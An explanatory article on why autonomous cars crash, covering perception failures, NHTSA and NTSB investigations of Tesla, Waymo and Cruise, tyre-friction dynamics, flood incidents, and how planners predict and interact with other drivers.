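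Chains and gate arms are hard for the sensors to detect because they are thin, and lidar may return only a few points from them. The software then has difficulty distinguishing a barrier across the whole lane from spray in the air. People also use other clues, so a driver who notices a post on each side of a car park entrance will look for a chain between them.

### Why do cars on driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles?

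In August 2021 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla cars that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. The inquiry began with 11 crashes and by June 2022 covered 16 collisions with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the cases with usable video, the driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact.

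Several perception faults could produce this pattern. A fire engine parked at an angle across a motorway lane is an unusual sight, so a detector may give it a low confidence score. A vehicle ahead can hide the fire engine until that vehicle changes lane. Radar may detect a strong reflection that the software ignores because the object isn't moving. NHTSA's figures don't show which of these happened in each crash.

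Flashing emergency lights, which are meant to make a vehicle easier for people to notice, may also cause the software to miss it. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the technology company Fujitsu tested four common image detectors on cars with emergency lights, using 14 flashing patterns. The detectors' confidence scores rose and fell as the lights flashed, and at night they could drop below the detection threshold. The software can then detect the car in one frame and lose it in the next.

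The researchers also trained detectors to cope with the flashing. For two of them, this raised the lowest confidence scores by 0.33 on average, which could easily bring a vehicle's score back above the threshold. The experiments don't establish that flashing lights caused any particular Tesla crash. A car's full system also combines many frames, so it may keep track of a vehicle that a single-image detector would briefly lose.

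Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added warnings to keep drivers attentive, since an attentive driver can stop for a fire engine that the software has missed. Crashes continued after the recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, just before midnight on 13 October 2026. It passed cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside.

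The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. FSD is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, and despite its name the driver must supervise it. Investigators had not confirmed that it was active, so the crash isn't yet evidence about the software. If the driver was telling the truth, two safeguards failed, because he wasn't supervising the system and the car neither kept him awake nor stopped when he fell asleep.

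### What happens when the cameras are blinded?

When a camera faces a low sun, glare may hide the car ahead. The software then produces the same list of objects as it would for an empty road. To tell the two situations apart, the system needs a separate check on whether its cameras are working well enough to trust.

Tesla introduced such a check when it began moving to cameras alone in 2021. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of whether the check works, covering an estimated 3.2 million cars with FSD (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). NHTSA had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the conditions impairing the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions,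 and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began working on an improved check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla had also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing the cameras' raw signal eliminated the loss of performance in glare, but the regulator still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

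Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the regulator listed six more recent incidents to examine. Nobody has published how far FSD drives in glare or fog, so these crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate, but they do show how the system failed, which is what investigators need to know when looking for a defect.

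In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that one request concerned an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Another concerned a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation is an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, and Digital Trends described it as still open in October 2026.

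Detecting sensor degradation late is a problem when a driver has to take over, and a worse one when nobody is at the wheel. A driverless car has to slow down or stop by itself, which it can only do if it detects the degradation in time.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, five cars were queuing at a stop sign beside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last car, went around the front of it and ran across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a very large SUV. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. These are the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

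Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If that is right, better detection would have helped very little, because the Suburban hid her from the cameras and the lidar until she emerged, and a sharper camera could not have seen through it.

A lower speed, however, might have prevented the collision. Over a given distance, hard braking takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. On Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. This is a rough estimate, because the margin is small and Waymo's figures are rounded. But she had come from the car's left and it hit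 her near its right headlight, so she was almost across its path, and a car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. A school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed inside it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding there, but that doesn't follow, because the car had recently turned left from a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. Gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the distance available.

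Based on its own model, Waymo argues that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. In the published version of that model, the imaginary driver starts at the same speed and position as the Waymo car, and only the reaction to the hazard differs. If Waymo used the model the same way here, the comparison supports the claim that its car reacts faster than a person, but it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving past that queue at 17 mph.

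NHTSA is investigating a similar question. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car was appropriately cautious, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The software could detect all of these. A planner can use them to treat a gap between queuing cars as a place where a child may appear, and slow the car enough to stop in time. Almost every gap will be empty, so slowing down will nearly always delay the car without preventing a collision, and its engineers have to decide how much delay to accept.

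## What happens when the car is wrong about its own grip on the road?

How quickly a car can brake or turn depends on the grip between its tyres and the road. On ice, that grip may be a quarter or less of what it is on dry asphalt. A car that plans for dry asphalt on an icy street can therefore slide into a delivery van it detected in good time, as in the earlier example.

### How much does ice change?

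Engineers describe grip with the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest horizontal force a tyre can produce divided by the load pressing it onto the road. On a level road, a car of mass $m$ can produce a force of at most $\mu mg$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives the car's greatest possible acceleration, $\mu g$, whether it is braking or turning. From a speed $v$, it therefore needs at least this distance to stop:

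$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

To follow a bend of radius $R$, the car needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$. This can't exceed $\mu g$ either, so the highest speed at which it can hold the bend is:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu gR}$$

| Friction coefficient | Typical surface | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Top speed in a bend of 50 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Dry asphalt | 12 m | 71 km/h |
| 0.5 | Wet asphalt | 20 m | 56 km/h |
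| 0.3 | Packed snow | 33 m | 44 km/h |
| 0.2 | Rough ice | 49 m | 36 km/h |
| 0.1 | Smooth ice | 98 m | 25 km/h |

The surfaces are only a rough guide to grip, because tyres and temperature also affect it. The distances leave out reaction time, which adds 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second.

### What does a dynamics model contain?

A planner's dynamics model may or may not include these limits. Landolfi and Dragan used one of the simplest kinds, a point mass, which treats the car as a dot with a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\Psi$ and a speed $s$:

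$$\dot{x}=s\cos\Psi,\qquad \dot{y}=s\sin\Psi,\qquad \dot{\Psi}=s\,\Theta,\qquad \dot{s}=a-cs$$

A dot over a letter means its rate of change. The controls are the steering $\Theta$ and the acceleration $a$, and $c$ is a drag that slows the car in proportion to its speed. The paper writes this drag as μ and calls it friction, but it isn't tyre grip. The model has no tyres, so the car can't skid. Although the planner's score discourages sharp steering, a steering value of 0.02 takes the car round a bend of 50 metres' radius as well at 300 km/h as at 30 km/h.

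A kinematic bicycle model adds the car's length. It merges each pair of wheels, front and rear, into a single wheel and assumes that each rolls in exactly the direction it points. In this model, a car with three metres between its axles needs to turn its front wheel 3.4 degrees to follow the same bend. The model is accurate enough for parking and gentle city driving, but it still leaves out skidding.

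A dynamic bicycle model adds the forces on the tyres. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, uses one in which the car's rate of turn, $r$, changes like this:

$$\dot{r}=\frac{1}{I_z}\left(l_f\left(F_{y,f}\cos\delta+F_{x,f}\sin\delta\right)-l_rF_{y,r}\right)$$

Here $F_{y,f}$ and $F_{y,r}$ are the sideways forces on the front and rear wheels, $F_{x,f}$ is the forward or braking force on the front wheel, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. The front and rear axles are at distances $l_f$ and $l_r$ from the car's centre of gravity, and $I_z$ is a measure of how strongly the car resists being spun. The front tyres turn the car into a bend, and the rear tyres keep its tail in line. The car runs wide if the front tyres lose grip first, and its tail swings out if the rear tyres do.

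Grip limits the combined force on each tyre:

$$\sqrt{F_x^2+F_y^2}\le\mu F_z$$

where $F_z$ is the load on the tyre. Braking and turning therefore share the same grip, and a tyre that uses 80 percent of it for braking has only 60 percent left for turning.

Ojala's model accounts for the load that moves between the front and rear wheels when the car brakes or accelerates. It leaves out the suspension, which would take many more measurements of the car to model. Because it merges the left and right wheels, it also can't represent a road with ice on only one side. A more detailed model could include both, but it would still need a value for μ, which depends on the road as well as the car.

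### Why does planning again help too late?

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a bend with a 50-metre radius at 50 km/h. Its model uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the bend is icy and the true value is 0.2. Following the bend at that speed requires a sideways acceleration of 3.9 m/s². According to the model, the car does not need to slow down because the limit is 7.8 m/s², but the tyres can supply only 2.0 m/s², which is too little to follow the bend.

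At that speed, the tightest curve the car can follow has a radius of 98 metres. Within 13 metres, or less than a second, it is about 75 centimetres outside its planned path. A two-metre-wide car that started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would now be leaving the lane.

Constant replanning corrects small errors well, but each new plan uses the same wrong friction value. As the car drifts wide, the planner steers more sharply, but the front tyres are already at their limit and can't turn the car any faster. Even if the software corrected the value at the start of the bend, slowing from 50 to 36 km/h on that ice would take 24 metres in a straight line, so the car needs the correct value before it reaches the bend.

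Replanning doesn't help when the car is braking in a straight line, either. Each new plan calls for harder braking than the last, but the tyres are already at their limit. Anti-lock brakes help the tyres use the available grip but can't increase it.

An autonomous car needs to estimate the grip on the road ahead. If it assumed that every road was icy, it would be safe from skids but so slow that few people would use it. Even on a dry summer day, it would have to do 25 km/h wherever it needed to stop within 12 metres.

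### Why is grip hard to know in advance?

A tyre produces force by slipping slightly. When a car brakes, its wheels turn a little too slowly to match its speed over the ground. Slip is this difference as a share of the car's speed. The force grows with slip up to a peak, which the friction coefficient determines, and beyond that the tyre slides.

A car can slow gently, at 1 m/s², on either dry asphalt or rough ice, so its sensors show only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1, which is true of almost any road. Ojala describes friction as "weakly observable" until the tyre reaches its peak force. Some researchers have tried to identify the surface from how steeply the force rises at low slip, but this measurement is noisy, and the slope doesn't always match the friction. A car could also brake hard for a moment to test the road, but this would be unpleasant for passengers and would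 measure only the patch it had just crossed.

Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, estimates friction after a drive is finished. It finds the places where the tyres slipped a lot, calculates the friction there and fits a curve to estimate the values in between. Cars could share the results to warn each other of slippery places. In simulation, the method did better than common ways of estimating friction during the drive. Ojala didn't test it on a real road, where a map could go out of date as soon as the temperature dropped.

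Friction measurements on a real vehicle can be fairly accurate, at least on a small scale. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimated friction from the accelerations of a one-tenth-scale car as it drove over tile and cardboard, and came within 5 to 10 percent of force-gauge measurements. At a true coefficient of 0.2, an estimate 10 percent too high would make a planner start emergency braking from 50 km/h between four and five metres too late, which is tolerable if the car keeps a margin. But the study didn't test ice or a full-sized car, and its method leaves out air drag and the shifting of load between wheels, which matter more at higher speeds.

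Cameras and weather data can give a warning before the tyres reach a slippery patch, but they don't measure grip. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes software trained on weather data and about 22,000 images from New York State's roadside cameras. It sorts roads into six conditions, such as dry, wet and severe snow, and was right 81.5 percent of the time on images from cameras it had not been trained on. None of the six categories is ice, and a thin layer of clear ice can look much like a wet road. The table above gives stopping distances of 20 metres on wet asphalt and 98 metres on smooth ice, so a car that mistook ice for a wet road could leave far too little room to stop.

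### How well do driverless cars cope with snow and ice?

Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart, and that a car which detects less traction adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) adds that the cars share their measurements with the rest of the fleet in the city and draw on the behaviour of other road users. By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and had practised losing traction on ice at closed test sites. This is a sensible combination of methods, but Waymo gives no error rate for its ice detection and no crash figures for winter driving.

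Tens of thousands of miles are far too few to calculate a crash rate. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. The rate is probably higher in snow, but a fleet could still drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash even if it were much worse than human drivers.

The record from paid service in snowy cities is also short. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that Waymo had 60 cars there and that police had responded to four minor crashes, none of them Waymo's fault. It doesn't mention ice or give the distance driven. Waymo is also testing in Fairbanks,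 Alaska, with a specialist at the wheel, according to a news report quoted in RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026).

There is little public evidence on how driverless cars crash on ice. The calculations show that a wrong friction value can cause a crash, but nobody outside the companies can say how often this happens. The best-documented recent failures on a dangerous surface involve water.

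### Why did Waymo cars drive into floods?

Flood water reduces a car's grip partly by lifting the car. For example, if a watertight car weighs 2.2 tonnes and has an underside of eight square metres, every 10 centimetres of water above the underside lifts it with a force roughly equal to the weight of 0.8 tonnes. The first 10 centimetres remove more than a third of the load on the tyres, and so more than a third of their grip. The car floats at about 28 centimetres. Moving water also pushes it sideways. A dynamics model for dry roads would still predict that the car could steer and brake.

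On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in its recall filing with NHTSA that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

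The error documented in the filing was the choice to continue after the software had detected the water and registered that it might be too deep. That doubt was enough reason to stop. A bad depth estimate may have contributed, but Waymo didn't say in the filing whether the software estimated the depth, and it left the space for the cause blank. Depth is hard to judge because the water hides the road, although a car with a detailed map could in principle compare the height of the water's surface with the mapped height of the road.

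Even a small doubt about its grip should strongly affect whether the car keeps driving. If the penalty for losing control is 1,000 points, as it was for a collision in the planner's score for the delivery van, a 5 percent chance of losing control carries an average penalty of 50 points. Driving on then makes sense only if the penalty for stopping is larger. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, since another car may hit the robotaxi from behind. This may be why the defect was limited to faster roads, but Waymo hasn't said so.

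Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim repair used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, but it didn't change what a car would do on reaching a flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall on 11 May, required an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

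The weakness of that repair showed nine days later in Atlanta. A journalist's 20-minute ride took two and a half hours because her Waymo got stuck in water three times, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It first pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a company agent had to reverse it out. Later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it took the right-hand lane under a bridge and got stuck, while other cars got through shallower water on the left.

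Waymo said the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory. Weather limits can't keep a car off a street that floods before the warning comes, or off one flooded by a burst water main. The journalist's account suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio. If the car entered the second flood at normal speed, it had either failed to detect the water or classified it as safe to drive through. The speed is a passenger's impression, though, and no published log confirms it.

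During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo car instead stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the only passable lanes, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded on flooded streets that day. Company staff needed half an hour to move one of them remotely to the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

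Stopping was probably the safer choice for the car on Oak Street, but it needed an accurate estimate of the water depth in each lane to move on safely and clear the way. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the storm and again on 23 November, this time before the rain arrived.

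## Why do autonomous cars misjudge what other road users will do?

An autonomous car also has to predict how other vehicles will move, because no sensor can measure that in advance. In the delivery van example, the robotaxi can pull out only if the oncoming car won't be in the gap at the same time. Where the oncoming car will be depends partly on physics and partly on what its driver wants.

### From a track to a decision

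Prediction starts from the oncoming car's track, which shows it travelling at a steady 10 metres per second. The car's label narrows down its possible movements, because a car can't step sideways, whereas a pedestrian can turn round on the spot and a tram has to follow its rails.

In most recent systems, a neural network trained on recorded traffic then predicts the possible paths and their probabilities. For the oncoming car, it might assign a 90 percent probability to driving straight through, 8 percent to slowing down to let the robotaxi go first, and 2 percent to turning into a driveway.

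When an autonomous car predicts several possible paths for another road user, it has to keep them separate. If a cyclist might pass a bollard on either side, the average of the two paths goes into the bollard. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021), a paper on robots in crowds, describes the same ambiguity about which side a pedestrian will pass on.

Finally, the planner scores its options against all the predicted paths. With the scores from the van example, the robotaxi gains only seven points by pulling out instead of braking, but loses 1,000 in a collision. It should pull out only if the chance of a collision is below 0.7 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent but the software estimates 0.5 percent, the car pulls out when it should brake. Such small probabilities can change the car's decision, and they are hard to estimate because recorded traffic contains few examples of unlikely behaviour.

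If the software misclassifies an object, it can predict the wrong path with high confidence, as it did in Uber's Tempe crash. Even when it classifies the object correctly, the prediction fails if the software has the wrong model of how that object moves.

### A towed pickup and a bus that bends

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The truck was driving straight, but the pickup's trailing wheels pointed to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and stuck out into the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner.

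Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction of the pickup's movement to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The company hasn't published the path its software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the truck, or that it would roll off in the direction of its wheels. To use invented numbers, if the wheels pointed 20 degrees to the left and the pickup was doing 30 mph, a model in which vehicles go where their wheels point would predict that the pickup would move more than two metres to the left within half a second, out of the Waymo car's way.

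The tow truck didn't stop. Several minutes later a second Waymo car, running the same software, hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty, and neither collision injured anyone.

Waymo began installing new software nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. Its recall covered 444 driving systems. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) leaves the cause blank and describes the remedy only as a new software release, so outsiders can't tell how the cars now predict a towed vehicle. A fairly crude rule might have been enough, because the pickup had been travelling at the same angle for some time and the safest guess was that it would continue.

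In San Francisco that March, the software in a driverless Cruise car had also relied on its model over the movement it could measure. An articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, was pulling out of a stop in front of the car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections at first, but the rear one then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.

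The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (The Robot Report). The crash moderately damaged the car and injured nobody (Claims Journal, 2023). The car used a more detailed model of the bus, which failed because one of its two inputs was a guess. Software that treated the back of the bus as an ordinary vehicle slowing down would probably have braked in time.

Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023. It updated all 300 affected systems on 25 March, two days after the crash, and concluded that the same situation would not cause another crash after the update. The recall report doesn't explain what the update changed.

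### What did the other driver intend?

Even with a perfect model of how vehicles move, an autonomous car would have to guess what other drivers intend. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the street that the Cruise car was entering, and braked hard mid-turn to avoid a frontal collision. The other car instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. The crash injured two people, according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (2022).

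Cruise argued in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that the other car's position "reasonably indicated that it would take a right". The police also put most of the fault on the other driver. But the car's speed was evidence against a right turn. On dry asphalt, a car can't take a tight corner with a 10-metre radius at more than about 20 mph. A driver who brakes firmly, at 3 m/s², needs about 40 metres to slow from 40 mph to that speed. If the car was closer to the corner than that and still going 40 mph, its driver was probably not about to turn. Cruise hasn't published the distance or said whether the other car was slowing.

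The Cruise car's prediction was wrong, and so was its decision to stop, which left it in the other car's path. Cruise switched off unprotected left turns and shrank its service area until it had new software on 6 July. The update improved prediction in similar conditions, and Cruise concluded that the new version would have avoided the crash by choosing a different path.

In the oldest of these cases, on 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, was about to turn right from a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. Google had recently programmed its cars to wait close to the kerb in such lanes, as human drivers do, so that others could pass on the left. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the way. The car stopped, let some vehicles pass and then edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph, where it touched the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph. Nobody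 was hurt, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016).

The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way, because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who had been watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to give way, according to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), published when the project was still part of Google. Engineers replayed thousands of variations of the incident in a simulator and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The case suggests that people cannot always correct such mistakes, since the test driver, who was best placed to do so, had made the same one.

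### Why can't the car predict first and plan afterwards?

Whether a bus gives way to an autonomous car depends partly on what the car does. A bus driver who sees the car waiting at the kerb will drive past it, but may brake if the car has already moved well out. The car therefore can't finish its prediction before choosing a plan, because each plan changes the prediction.

Suppose a robotaxi's lane is ending and a human driver is coming up slightly behind it in the next lane. Each can go first or let the other go. In this table of invented payoffs, the robotaxi's comes first and the human's second:

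| | Human slows down | Human keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi merges ahead | 3, 1 | −100, −100 |
| Robotaxi waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the robotaxi merges and the human slows down, or the robotaxi waits and the human keeps going. The payoffs don't determine which will happen.

If $p$ is the probability that the human slows down for a merging robotaxi, merging is worth $3p-100(1-p)$ on average. For simplicity, suppose the human is equally likely to slow down if the robotaxi waits. Waiting is then worth $1-p$ on average, so merging is better only if $p$ is above about 97 percent.

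Software that predicts the human driver's behavior from speed alone might put $p$ at 5 percent because the driver is holding a steady speed. The robotaxi then waits, and in dense traffic it also waits for the next car and the one after that. Software that assumes everyone gives way puts $p$ at 100 percent, so the robotaxi always merges. If only nine drivers in ten would slow down, merging has an average payoff of −7.3.

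### The freezing robot

The waiting robotaxi has a close relative in robotics. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in 2010, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, set out the mathematics. A robot that plans a path $f^{R}$ through a crowd of $n$ people tries to minimise its expected cost:

$$J(f^{R})=\int c\left(f^{R},f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\right)\,p\left(f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z\right)\,df$$

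The cost $c$ rises with the length of the path and with any collision. The term $p$ is the probability of the people's paths $f^{1}$ to $f^{n}$, given the robot's observations $z$. The robot's own path doesn't appear in $p$, so in this model its movements can't affect anyone else's.

Trautman showed that the robot can freeze even when it knows every person's path exactly. It then has to plan around those fixed paths, and as more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill it until no free route remains. Even two people walking side by side can force the robot into a long detour, although they would willingly have moved apart. Many engineers had blamed the freezing on uncertain predictions, in which each person's possible positions spread out over time until they covered the whole room. Such uncertainty does block more of the space, but removing it doesn't solve the problem.

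People get through crowds because they make room for each other. A robot could assume that everyone will get out of its way, but Trautman rejected this as obnoxious and potentially dangerous. He instead modelled the robot and the people together:

$$p\left(f^{R},f\mid z\right)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\psi\left(f^{R},f\right)\prod_{i}p\left(f^{i}\mid z\right)$$

The product contains a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The function $\psi$ links these predictions by contributing a factor $1-\alpha e^{-d^{2}/2h^{2}}$ for every pair at every moment, where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ is between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to between 0.1 and 0.01 when they are in the same place. This makes combinations of paths that lead to a collision very unlikely,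 and in the most likely combinations both move aside a little. If one person keeps walking straight at the robot, this evidence gradually outweighs the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes round.

Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of his method did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not anticipate cooperation hit a wall while trying to make way.

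These results are good evidence that cooperation matters in a crowd. They are weaker evidence of how much a car should trust other drivers at 40 mph, when it has little time to notice that one isn't cooperating.

### Planning for a reaction

Cars could instead use a model of how a driver will respond to each possible move. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put one planning problem inside another:

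$$\mathbf{u}_R^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}R_R\left(x,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^*(x,\mathbf{u}_R)\right)$$

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x,\mathbf{u}_R)\approx\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H}R_H\left(x,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H\right)$$

Here $x$ is the current state of the road, $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ are the controls of the robot car and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their scores. For each plan it considers, the robot car computes the human's best response and scores the plan by the result. The car merged behind the human when its planner treated the human as a moving obstacle, but with the nested model it merged ahead, predicting that the human would brake.

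The car had learned no signals, but it behaved in ways nobody had programmed. It backed up slightly at an intersection to get a human to go first, and it blocked two lanes to make people switch to a third. A user study by Sadigh and colleagues suggested that such moves influence real people as intended.

In the merge above, this planner would always go first. Once the robotaxi has merged, the human gets 1 point for slowing down and −100 for keeping going, so the planner predicts that the human will slow down. But a driver who is looking at a phone doesn't choose a response at all. Sadigh and colleagues also describe a noisy version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{R_H}$, but with these payoffs the probability of keeping going is still almost zero. Google's car in effect made the same assumption, that the bus would slow down.

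*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) addresses part of this problem by having the car test how a human driver reacts. The planner rewards actions that reduce its uncertainty about the human's driving style or attention, so the car may inch forward and measure the reaction before it commits. Landolfi and Dragan, who proposed that cars follow nearby drivers, co-wrote the paper.

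Suppose the robotaxi in the merge indicates and moves slightly towards the line. Nine drivers in ten would let it in, and 95 percent of those ease off within a second. Of the drivers who wouldn't let it in, 2 percent ease off anyway. A driver who eases off is then 99.8 percent likely to yield, well above the 97 percent needed to merge. If the driver doesn't ease off, the probability falls to about 31 percent and the robotaxi should wait. The method works only if the small move is itself safe, which it may not have been for the Google car, because that car was already within touching distance of the bus's path.

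### How good is prediction in rare situations?

Researchers usually score a predictor by comparing its paths with recorded traffic. One common measure, the minimum final displacement error, is the distance between a road user's actual position at the end of the prediction and the nearest of the $K$ predicted end points:

$$\text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\left\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_T-y_T\right\rVert$$

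Here $y_T$ is the actual position at time $T$, and $\hat{y}^{\,k}_T$ is the end of predicted path $k$. A related measure averages the error along the whole path. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the actual position, often two metres.

A predictor's average error can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one predictor is off by 1 metre for 9,999 ordinary cars and by 30 metres for one car that goes straight on from a turn lane. Its average error is 1.003 metres. A second predictor is off by 1.1 metres for the ordinary cars and by 3 metres for the car in the turn lane, so its average error is 1.1 metres. The first predictor scores better, although the second is probably safer.

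The minimum also ignores the probability the software assigns to each path. If the software gives a right turn 97 percent and going straight 3 percent, and the other car goes straight, the straight path may match almost perfectly and the score will be excellent. But a planner that relied on the probabilities may already have stopped the autonomous car in the wrong place.

*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 322 two-party crashes in California between 2018 and January 2024, all with the automation on. It identified two significant causes of crashes at intersections, habitual violations and "expectations of certain behavior". Cruise's left-turn crash involved both, since one driver broke the lane rule and the software had predicted that the driver would obey it. The study has the same weakness as other attempts to assign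 causes from the companies' own reports, and it doesn't measure how often predictions fail.

Cruise did publish one such figure. Before the software update, its cars had made more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, with one crash of this kind. Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without another such crash to show with 95 percent confidence that the update had brought the rate below one in 123,560. It had disabled these turns until the update was ready, so it must have relied mainly on simulation or on replaying the recorded data to conclude that the new software would have avoided the crash.

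Replaying a crash fairly tests how new software would handle that crash, but only until the software acts differently from the old software. After that, the recorded driver can't react to the change. Engineers can substitute a simulated driver who does react, but they need an accurate model of how people respond to the car, and a mistake in that model could hide the same mistake in the software.

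## Why do autonomous cars get in the way of ambulances, fire engines and police?

An ambulance on its way to a patient may go through a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road, so predictions based on ordinary traffic are often wrong. Other drivers also have to get out of its way, and the law specifies only roughly how. Most of the evidence on how autonomous cars handle these situations comes from firefighters, dispatchers and bystanders' videos.

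### What does the law leave to drivers?

When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and a red light showing, California's Vehicle Code requires other drivers to move to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until it has passed. Drivers also may not drive over an unprotected fire hose, must generally keep out of a block where firefighters are dealing with an emergency, and must obey a police officer's directions. Engineers can turn most of these rules into code fairly directly.

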